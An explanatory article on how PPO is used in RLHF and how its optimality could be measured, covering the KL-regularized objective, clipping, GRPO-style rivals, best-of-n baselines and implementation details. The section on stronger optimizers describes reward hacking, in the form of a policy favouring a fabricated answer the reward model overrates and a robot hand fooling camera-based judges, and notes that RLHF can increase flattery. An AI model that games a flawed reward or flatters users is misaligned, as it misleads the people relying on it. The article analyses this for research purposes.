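# Is PPO close to the best algorithm for RLHF, and how could that be tested?

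## How PPO is used to train language models from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on the second model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the first algorithm to become standard for the last step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for simulated robots and video games, and researchers applied it to language models two years later. Most of the many rivals published since then change one part of PPO and keep the rest, so judging them requires knowing what each part does.

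### Three stages of training

Most later work follows the recipe OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). The recipe starts from a pretrained language model, a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. InstructGPT's training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts. Later stages start from the resulting model and keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how far further training moves the model from that starting point.

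The second stage produces the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model trains on all of them. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

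$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training raises the probability that this formula gives to the choices people made. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that adding five points to every score would change nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

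The resulting score is useful but often wrong. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on people whose judgments were not used in training. The models predicted 69.6% of these people's choices correctly, compared with 72.4% for the people they were trained on. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so part of the error comes from human disagreement, which no reward model could remove.

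The third stage is reinforcement learning, which needs prompts but no new human labels. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts. The language model, called the policy at this stage, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm updates the policy's weights. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers and repeat the process, although most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from the supervised models.

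### The objective

If the policy simply maximized the reward model's score, it would drift towards whatever text the reward model overrates. The objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\,\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over those answers of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, in units that go by the name of nats. The weight $\beta$ sets the price. In practice each sampled answer receives an adjusted reward,

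$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

so an answer that the policy now produces twice as often as the reference model did costs $0.69\,\beta$, and one that it produces ten times as often costs $2.3\,\beta$.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the KL penalty to keep the policy varied and to keep its answers within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. They also asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare, so for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target.

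$J$ doesn't specify how to find a good policy, so PPO and competing online algorithms can all optimize the same $J$ and differ only in how they do it. A higher reward alone doesn't show that a run did better, because the run may have achieved it through more divergence.

### PPO step by step

The obstacle to maximizing $J$ directly is that choosing a token is a discrete act. The weights affect the reward only through which tokens happen to come up, and ordinary backpropagation can't pass through that choice. Policy-gradient methods get round it with an identity. The expected reward is a sum over possible answers, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. Its gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$, and because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, that equals the average of $R(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over answers the policy itself samples.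 Samples are easy to get. The log-probability of an answer is also the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which splits the update token by token:

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $\hat A_t$ is a weight that measures how good the choice turned out to be. The simplest weight is the reward for the whole answer. Tokens from high-scoring answers then become more likely in proportion to that reward.

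That estimate is right on average but extremely noisy. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, worth 11 and 10 points, and raising one particular weight increases the log-probability of the better answer at a rate of 0.5 and decreases the other's at the same rate. The true gradient is 0.25. A single sample, weighted by its raw reward, gives either 5.5 or −5, so each is off by 5.25 and half of them have the wrong sign. If 10.5 is first subtracted from both rewards, the better answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the worse gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so every sample equals the true gradient. The number subtracted is called a baseline. Subtracting the same baseline from every answer's reward doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero, even when multiplied by a constant. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which measures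 how much better a choice did than the baseline predicted.

PPO learns its baseline with a second network, the value model or critic, which reads a partial answer and predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. It is trained with squared error against the reward that actually arrived. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) initialized this network from the reward model's weights and kept it completely separate from the policy, because early value updates to a shared network damaged the pretrained policy. InstructGPT's value model also started from the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models trained unstably.

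With a value for every prefix, PPO can ask at each token whether things just got better or worse. The one-step surprise is $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which RLHF almost always sets to 1. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the present surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights:

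$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Take an answer of three tokens with a final reward of 1, and ignore the KL penalty. Before each token the value model predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, so the surprises are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6. With $\lambda=0$ those are the advantages, and the second token's is negative because the prediction fell from 0.7 to 0.4 after it. With $\lambda=1$ each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The second token's advantage is now positive because the final reward was higher than the 0.7 predicted before it. A higher $\lambda$ relies less on the value model and more on the final outcome, which makes the advantages noisier. A common default in language-model training is 0.95, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In this example it gives 0.46, 0.27 and 0.6, much closer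 to the advantages at $\lambda=1$ than at $\lambda=0$.

The last part is the one that gives PPO its name. Generating answers is expensive, so it's tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio $\rho_t$: the probability that the current policy gives to the token $a_t$, divided by the probability that the old policy, the one that sampled the batch, gave to it. (The old policy here is a recent snapshot and shouldn't be confused with the reference model, which stays frozen for the whole run.) Maximizing $\rho_t\hat A_t$ without limit produces destructively large updates, so PPO maximizes a clipped version:

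$$L=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, clipping replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. PPO then takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the replacement has an effect only when it lowers the objective.

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
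|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no gradient |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | probability goes down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | probability goes up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no gradient |

Once a good token has become 1.5 times as likely, the objective is flat with respect to its ratio, so the token gets no further push. A bad token with the same ratio still gets a full push downwards. Bad tokens can easily become more likely by accident, because all tokens share the same weights and an update that favours one can also raise another. The minimum in the objective lets PPO correct these mistakes however high the ratio has risen. The clip removes the incentive to raise a good token's ratio beyond 1.2, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from going higher or pull it back down.

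At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio equals 1, so the clip has no effect. Lambert reports that developers often run PPO on language models with just one step per batch, in which case the clip never takes effect and only the KL penalty limits how far the model moves. Practice varies widely. Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 model family that Lambert helped develop, took four PPO passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep that run stable.

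A full PPO run therefore uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. In each round, the policy samples answers, the reward model scores each answer at its final token, and the reference model provides the KL penalty at every token. PPO uses the value model's predictions to convert these scores and penalties into advantages, then updates both the policy and the value model.

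### From robots to text

The first evidence for PPO came from a very different setting. Schulman and colleagues chose clipping after experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each, using policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best variant with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. Using neither averaged −0.39, because on one task the trained policy scored far below a random one.

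In the original PPO paper, PPO outperformed the other algorithms on almost all the robot tasks. Of the 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 and ACER, an older actor-critic algorithm, won 18 when scores were averaged over all of training. Over the last 100 episodes, which reflect final performance, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. The paper's case for PPO was that it was simple, learned quickly and worked across many tasks.

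The robot policies began from random weights, while an RLHF policy begins as a model that already writes fluently. A bad update can do more damage to it, but its first samples are already sensible and the KL penalty keeps it near that good starting point. Lambert therefore argues that PPO's own limit on step size matters far less in fine-tuning than it does for agents that learn from scratch. If he is right, the large gap between 0.82 and −0.39 is weak evidence about whether the clip matters for a language model.

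The environment is also simpler than in many games, where the next state depends on chance or on an opponent. In text generation, the next state is always the current text plus the chosen token, so the only randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. An algorithm can sample repeatedly from the same prompt, which makes it easy to estimate a baseline by averaging the rewards of several answers. Critic-free methods such as RLOO and GRPO do this instead of training a value model.

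Finally, a robot or a game player collects rewards along the way, whereas a language model gets one score from the reward model for the finished answer. There is no good reason to give early tokens less credit, so $\gamma=1$. Ouyang and colleagues described their environment as a bandit, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and the episode ends. The value model provides token-level estimates by predicting the final score from a partial answer. One of the main disputes over PPO and its rivals is whether those predictions are accurate enough to justify a fourth network.

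OpenAI applied PPO to language models in three papers. Ziegler and colleagues used it to tune a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Trained on 5,000 human comparisons per task, their models wrote passages that people preferred to the untuned model's at least 86% of the time on two tests of style. Their summarization models were less convincing because they mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and more than 64,000 comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. With InstructGPT, OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to general requests. People preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

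These results made PPO the default. They are strong evidence for RLHF but much weaker evidence for PPO in particular, because InstructGPT was not compared with a model trained by another reinforcement learning algorithm. Its baselines were GPT-3 with and without a helpful prompt, the supervised model, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public instruction datasets.

### Whether PPO is still dominant

Recent overviews still present PPO as the main algorithm for RLHF. Liu and colleagues call it "one of the most widely adopted methods in RLHF", and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the workhorse for aligning language models with human preferences. Accounts of which algorithms developers have used since 2024 give a rather different picture.

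DeepSeek is the clearest case. It trained the first version of DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO, using rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of several research projects that follows the company's January 2025 report on the model. ByteDance's DAPO modifies GRPO, and MiniMax introduced an algorithm called CISPO with its M1 model, according to *APPO* (2026), a paper on training agents. PPO with a value model is still in use. *T1* (September 2026), a recipe for agents that carry out long tasks in a command-line terminal, uses a value model as large as the policy and trains it for a full pass over the task set before it starts training the policy.

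| Model or system | Year | Algorithm | Probability ratio and clip | Value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | PPO | kept | kept |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | PPO | kept | kept |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | GRPO | kept | dropped |
| DAPO (ByteDance) | 2025 | modified GRPO | kept, with a higher upper limit (1.28) | dropped |
| MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | CISPO | ratio kept; the clip caps a token's weight and never removes its gradient | dropped |
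| T1 | 2026 | PPO | kept | kept, at full size |

The full 2022 PPO recipe, with a value model and GAE, is now one option among several, and in some areas a minority one. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search and read to answer questions, found that most recent papers used GRPO and a second group used PPO. Every system in the table still counts as PPO if the name covers any policy gradient with a probability ratio and some form of clip.

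These disclosures are also limited evidence of which algorithm is dominant in RLHF. DeepSeek-R1's rewards came from rules that check an answer, and Lambert describes GRPO as particularly popular for reasoning tasks, where such checks are available. A developer could well use GRPO for mathematics and another algorithm when the score comes from a model of human preferences. GRPO's popularity in published work shows that many teams found they could do without a value model when rewards were checkable, but it doesn't show which methods they use with learned rewards.

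There is less evidence about the largest American developers. Lambert writes that it was "largely known" that ChatGPT's training used a variant of PPO, but in his chapter on reinforcement learning he names no algorithm for any later OpenAI model, or for any Claude or Gemini model. The closest he comes to describing current practice at the frontier is to say that many leading labs have quietly reported using score centering, a 2026 correction for small differences between the software that samples answers and the software that trains on them. That report is second-hand, and score centering is an add-on that works with several algorithms. These companies may have published details that his textbook doesn't include. Still, claims that PPO dominates preference training at the frontier in 2026 are probably extrapolations from ChatGPT's launch, and similar claims about GRPO are probably based on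 reasoning models whose makers chose to publish.

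## What it would mean for PPO to be close to optimal

Calling PPO close to optimal could mean that it nearly maximizes the objective $J$ from the previous section. It could also mean that people like the resulting model almost as much as any model the same data could produce, or that no other method produces a similar model with less compute and engineering. Whether PPO nearly maximizes $J$ is the only one of these questions with an exact mathematical answer. One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the reward model is faulty, PPO could maximize $J$ almost perfectly and still produce a model that confidently writes nonsense. A method that reaches a lower $J$ could be the sensible choice if it needs a tenth of the compute and engineering.

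### The best attainable score

Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Now define a new distribution over answers:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's reward over $\beta$. The normalizer $Z$ makes the results sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. When this expression replaces $r(y)$ in $J$, the reference model cancels out and leaves

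$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the one best policy, its score is $\beta\log Z$, and every other policy scores lower by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. This shortfall is the optimality gap. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states these results in one lemma. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, use the gap to decide which pairs of answers are worth paying people to compare. With many prompts, the best score and the gap are averages over the prompts.

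Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the reference model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then $Z=0.7+0.2e^2+0.1e^4\approx 7.64$, and the ceiling is $0.5\times\log 7.64\approx 1.017$.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three answers | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) | $J$ | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 0% |
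| Always the third answer | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.849 | 73% |
| A trained policy | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.962 | 91% |
| Optimum | 0.09, 0.19, 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 | 1.017 | 100% |

The policy with the highest reward isn't the best one, because its extra divergence penalty outweighs its extra reward. The last column divides a policy's improvement over the reference model by the largest possible improvement. For the trained policy, that is 0.562 out of 0.617, or 91%. A ratio of raw scores would be meaningless because reward models have no natural zero. Adding five points to every reward would raise that ratio from 95% (0.962 out of 1.017) to 99%, but the share of the improvement would stay at 91%.

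A small gap can mean little if the reference model almost never finds a good answer, because the optimum itself may then hardly differ from the reference model. *SAGE* (2026) proves a bound on this difference for rewards that arrive only at the end of an answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other earns 0, and the reference model is right once in 10,000 tries. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum is right about 7 times in 10,000, so an algorithm could reach it exactly and still produce a useless model. With $\beta=0.05$, the optimum is right more than 99.99% of the time, but it is hard to find a correct answer to learn from, since 1,000 samples from the reference model have a less than 10% chance of including one.

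A large gap isn't always due to the algorithm, either. The formula compares a policy with every possible distribution over answers, including ones that the network can't represent. The code may also be maximizing something other than $J$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that some common ways of computing the KL penalty's gradient fail to move a policy towards $\pi^*$. One of them in effect penalizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. In the three-answer example, an algorithm that perfectly maximized the objective with this reversed penalty would settle at probabilities of about 0.17, 0.09 and 0.74, with a $J$ of 0.987. The missing 5% of the gain would be due to a bug, so more training wouldn't recover it.

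### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute $Z$ by summing over them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore treats the closed form as an idealized calculation and PPO as one way to solve the problem approximately.

$Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, so an alternative is to estimate it from a sample of scored answers. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) proposes this for rewards of 0 or 1. The only unknown in $Z$ is then how often the reference model is right, which can be estimated from a moderate number of samples unless success is very rare.

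The ceiling is harder to estimate when rewards are graded. In the three-answer example, the third answer contributes 5.46 of the 7.64 in $Z$, although the reference model gives it only one time in ten. A sample of ten answers misses it 35% of the time. The estimated ceiling is then about 0.44, and the trained policy, at 0.962, appears to have beaten the maximum. Over many such samples, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is right, because occasional large overestimates offset the many low values. Taking the logarithm shrinks those overestimates, so the estimated ceiling tends to be too low. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this bias falls in proportion to one over the number of answers sampled.

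For a real reward model, the required number of samples can be impractically large. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) estimates that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate of $Z$ would need about $10^{40}$ samples. This is because $Z$ depends almost entirely on answers that score around ten standard deviations above the mean, which the reference model would produce about once in $10^{23}$ tries. It's doubtful that any real text deserves such a score, so at low values of $\beta$ the theoretical optimum may consist largely of answers that the reward model overrates.

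We can tell whether PPO is closer to optimal than another algorithm by comparing their values of $J$, without knowing the maximum, $\beta\log Z$. The maximum is the same for both, so the difference in $J$ is exactly the difference between their optimality gaps. $J$ is easy to estimate from a policy's own samples, as *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) points out for an equivalent quantity. This comparison doesn't show whether either algorithm is close to optimal.

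Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) measured the distance from the optimum in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* by bounding $\log Z$ from above and below. The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from $\pi^*$, so they chose tasks where they could get one. Their target distributions correspond to $\beta=1$, which makes the KL divergence from the target equal to the optimality gap. When a 33-million-parameter story model had to write stories that a classifier would call toxic, PPO ended 0.98 nats from the optimum, the best of the six methods they tried. On product reviews with a chosen sentiment, PPO ended 1.04 nats away and the best method 0.55, though PPO's result was noisy (±0.31). When the task was to write 15 tokens that lead into a given ending, PPO ended 19.4 nats away, and the best method, which learned from exact samples of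 the target, ended 13.3 away. The models were tiny and none of the rewards came from human preferences, but these results directly measure how close PPO came to optimal, and they range from quite close to very far.

Matrenok and colleagues' work also suggests a test that should be feasible on larger models. They replace an answer's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $Z$ is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ for any reward model. With $\beta=0.1$, the reference model scores 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.770. Someone could train PPO on quantile rewards and calculate what share of the attainable gain it achieves, with some error from estimating the quantiles. Matrenok and colleagues used quantile rewards in a new algorithm,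 which they compared with DPO and two similar methods but not with PPO.

### Best-of-n sampling and reward-against-KL curves

A cheaper yardstick needs no training at all. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The result is a policy too, with its own average reward and its own KL divergence from the reference model. The standard formula for the divergence is

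$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 1.84 nats at $n=16$.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have treated it as exact. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the $n$ samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is usually true of long answers but not of a yes, a no or a number. On short-answer tasks, a plot that relies on the formula therefore overstates the divergence best-of-n needs to reach a given reward, which makes any other algorithm on the plot look better by comparison.

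For long answers, best-of-n is a demanding standard. Its answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, a limit it reaches when there are no ties. For $n=16$ that limit is 94.12%. By the closed form, with win rate as the reward, the best possible policy with the same divergence would win 94.13% of the time. Beirami and colleagues also cite several experiments in which best-of-n matched or beat KL-regularized reinforcement learning at equal divergence. A PPO run that falls clearly below best-of-n at the same KL divergence could therefore have earned more reward without diverging further.

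However, best-of-n sampling is a practical comparison only at small KL divergences from the initial policy. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per answer, whereas a trained policy can diverge that far while generating each answer only once.

We can compare methods over a range of divergences by plotting average reward against KL divergence from the reference model. The points on each method's curve come from runs with different values of $\beta$ or from successive checkpoints of one run. The closed-form optimum for every value of $\beta$ would trace the highest possible curve. Beirami and colleagues describe such curves as the customary way to compare alignment methods. The curves give a fairer comparison than a table of final rewards, which leaves out divergence.

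The three-answer example shows that a curve adds information even when the values of $J$ are known. At the trained policy's divergence of 0.68 nats, the highest possible average reward is about 1.304, and the policy's average is 1.300. The policy is almost on the best possible curve, and it loses 9% of the gain because training stopped too early for a $\beta$ of 0.5. Best-of-8 has a slightly higher $J$, at 0.972, but it is further below the curve, with an average reward of 1.51 at 1.08 nats, where 1.55 is possible. A developer who saw only the two values of $J$ might replace the training algorithm when training for longer would be better.

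### Why a stronger optimizer can give worse answers

So far, the reward has been the reward model's score. This score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, which nobody observes directly. The true reward is how highly people would rate the answer if they fully understood it.

Suppose the third answer in the example is a confident fabrication whose true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 2 because the people who supplied the comparisons didn't check it. The true rewards are then 0, 1 and 0, so a policy's average true reward is the probability that it gives the second answer. The reference model scores 0.20, the trained policy scores 0.30, and always giving the third answer scores 0. The optimum scores 0.19, so a better optimizer that closed the last 9% of the gap would produce a worse model than the one it started from.

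*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collects many examples of errors of this kind. In one, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and it learned to move between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it was grasping. In another, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. Reward models trained on these judgments learn the same mistakes, and optimization pushes the policy towards any mistake that raises the score. More labels from the same people wouldn't help much, because they would contain the same mistakes.

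The KL penalty only partly protects against errors in the reward model. Putting 1% of a policy's probability on an answer that the reference model gives once in a billion tries adds about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues similarly that a KL penalty can't fix a reward whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

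A strong optimizer need not be less safe than a weak one, because a developer can raise $\beta$ or stop training early. In the example, that would bring the policy back to roughly where the trained policy stood. If every algorithm is given the same $\beta$ and the same number of steps, and people are then asked which model they prefer, the weaker optimizer may win because it didn't get far enough to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A fair comparison has to let each algorithm stop at its own best point, and it should plot both true and proxy reward against KL divergence. How large the problem is in practice is an empirical question, covered in the section on reward hacking. Rewards from tests or known answers leave less room for error, though code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

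### The goals a comparison should score

If $J$ isn't the goal, a comparison needs a list of what is. Six goals cover most of what developers and users care about.

| Goal | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| True preference | Blind choices by people whose judgments did not train the reward model |
| Honesty | Accuracy on questions with known answers, and whether the model abandons a right answer when a user objects |
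| Diversity | How many different good answers appear in repeated samples |
| Retained abilities | Tests, before and after, of skills the training did not target |
| Stability | Spread of results across seeds, and the share of runs that fail |
| Cost | Compute, memory, human labels and staff time, including the tuning runs |

Human preferences conflict with honesty when people reward the wrong things. Casper and colleagues note that a model can win approval by sounding confident or by agreeing with the person. They also note that RLHF has made such flattery worse in some cases, although how much of it RLHF causes is unclear. An algorithm that is better at winning human comparisons could therefore produce a less honest model.

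Diversity is a more surprising case, because maximizing the objective doesn't require a policy to give up all of it. The optimum reweights the reference model by reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) emphasizes, so two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative frequency they had before training. Trained policies often settle instead on a few of many equally rewarded solutions, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This is a failure to optimize $J$, but it lowers $J$ only slightly, so an algorithm could reach 99% of the attainable gain and still give every user the same poem. For example, dropping one of two equally good and equally likely answers lowers $J$ by $\beta\log 2$, which is 0.035 points when $\beta$ is 0.05.

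Raising $\beta$ strengthens the KL penalty, which *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found to preserve diversity but lower accuracy on the training tasks. The penalty can improve performance on new problems when the starting model is already capable, but it mostly holds back a weak one. Retaining abilities involves a similar tradeoff, since a policy that stays near the reference model is likely to keep its skills. KL divergence is only a rough guide to skill loss, because it measures how much the text has changed, not which skills the change has damaged.

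Stability tends to conflict with cost. For example, Tülu 3 took only one pass over each batch when training its largest model. An average over successful runs also leaves out the cost of the failed ones.

Cost should be one of the goals because the money could be spent on other things. Lambert writes that RLHF takes more compute, data and time than training on example answers, and Casper and colleagues point out that developers with a limited budget must choose between more human feedback and better human feedback. If a simpler algorithm reaches 88% of the attainable gain and PPO reaches 91%, the savings from using the simpler one might buy enough careful comparisons to correct the reward model's worst errors. In the three-answer example, fixing the score of one answer matters far more than closing the rest of the gap.

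Which method uses the least compute also depends on how much the model will be used. Best-of-16 needs no training, but it generates 15 extra answers for every query. A PPO run that samples a million answers during training generates as many as best-of-16 discards over about 67,000 queries. PPO also needs compute for gradient steps and tuning runs, so the model must serve more queries than that, perhaps several times more, before PPO uses less compute overall. A research group that needs 5,000 good answers should probably use best-of-n, while a company that serves millions of queries a day would make up for the samples used in training within hours.

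## Getting a PPO baseline right

When a paper reports beating PPO, the result applies to one implementation with one set of settings, and implementations can perform very differently. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with plain PPO and with a version that had seven modifications. Plain PPO solved 5% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the modified version solved 60%. A rival that solved 30% would beat plain PPO but lose to the modified version. Both versions keep the clipped objective and the value model, so a paper could accurately call either of them PPO.

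### The details behind PPO's lead over TRPO

PPO's reputation rests partly on an unequal comparison with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which puts a hard limit on the KL divergence between one policy and the next. Researchers widely credited PPO's better scores to clipping. But *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) found nine features in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. For example, the code divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread, sometimes lowered the learning rate during training, and clipped changes in the value model's predictions. Most of these features work with TRPO too, so Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without them on three simulated robots, using at least 80 agents for each score.

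| Task | PPO with details | PPO without | TRPO with details | TRPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

Across the three tasks, adding the implementation details changed a score by as much as 557 points, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by at most 242. On Humanoid, PPO with the details beats TRPO without them by 220 points, but TRPO with the details beats PPO without them by 356, so the 220-point gap alone doesn't show that clipping is better.

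Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clip from PPO and got scores of 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three tasks, not far from the full version's. The comparison favored the unclipped version, because they searched for its best combination of implementation details but used OpenAI's fixed set for standard PPO. Many of these details, such as normalizing joint angles, are irrelevant to language models, and RLHF has its own list.

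### Settings for training on a learned reward

Two open studies document that list best. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt OpenAI's summarization work with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and ran four seeds. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested the components of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

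Both groups start the value model from the reward model, as OpenAI did. Zheng and colleagues also tried starting it from the supervised model with a new output layer, and training converged to similar results. Training the value model before the first policy update made early training steadier, so they recommend this instead of a learning-rate warm-up. The starting point matters far more for long answers than for summaries like Huang and colleagues', which were at most 53 tokens long.

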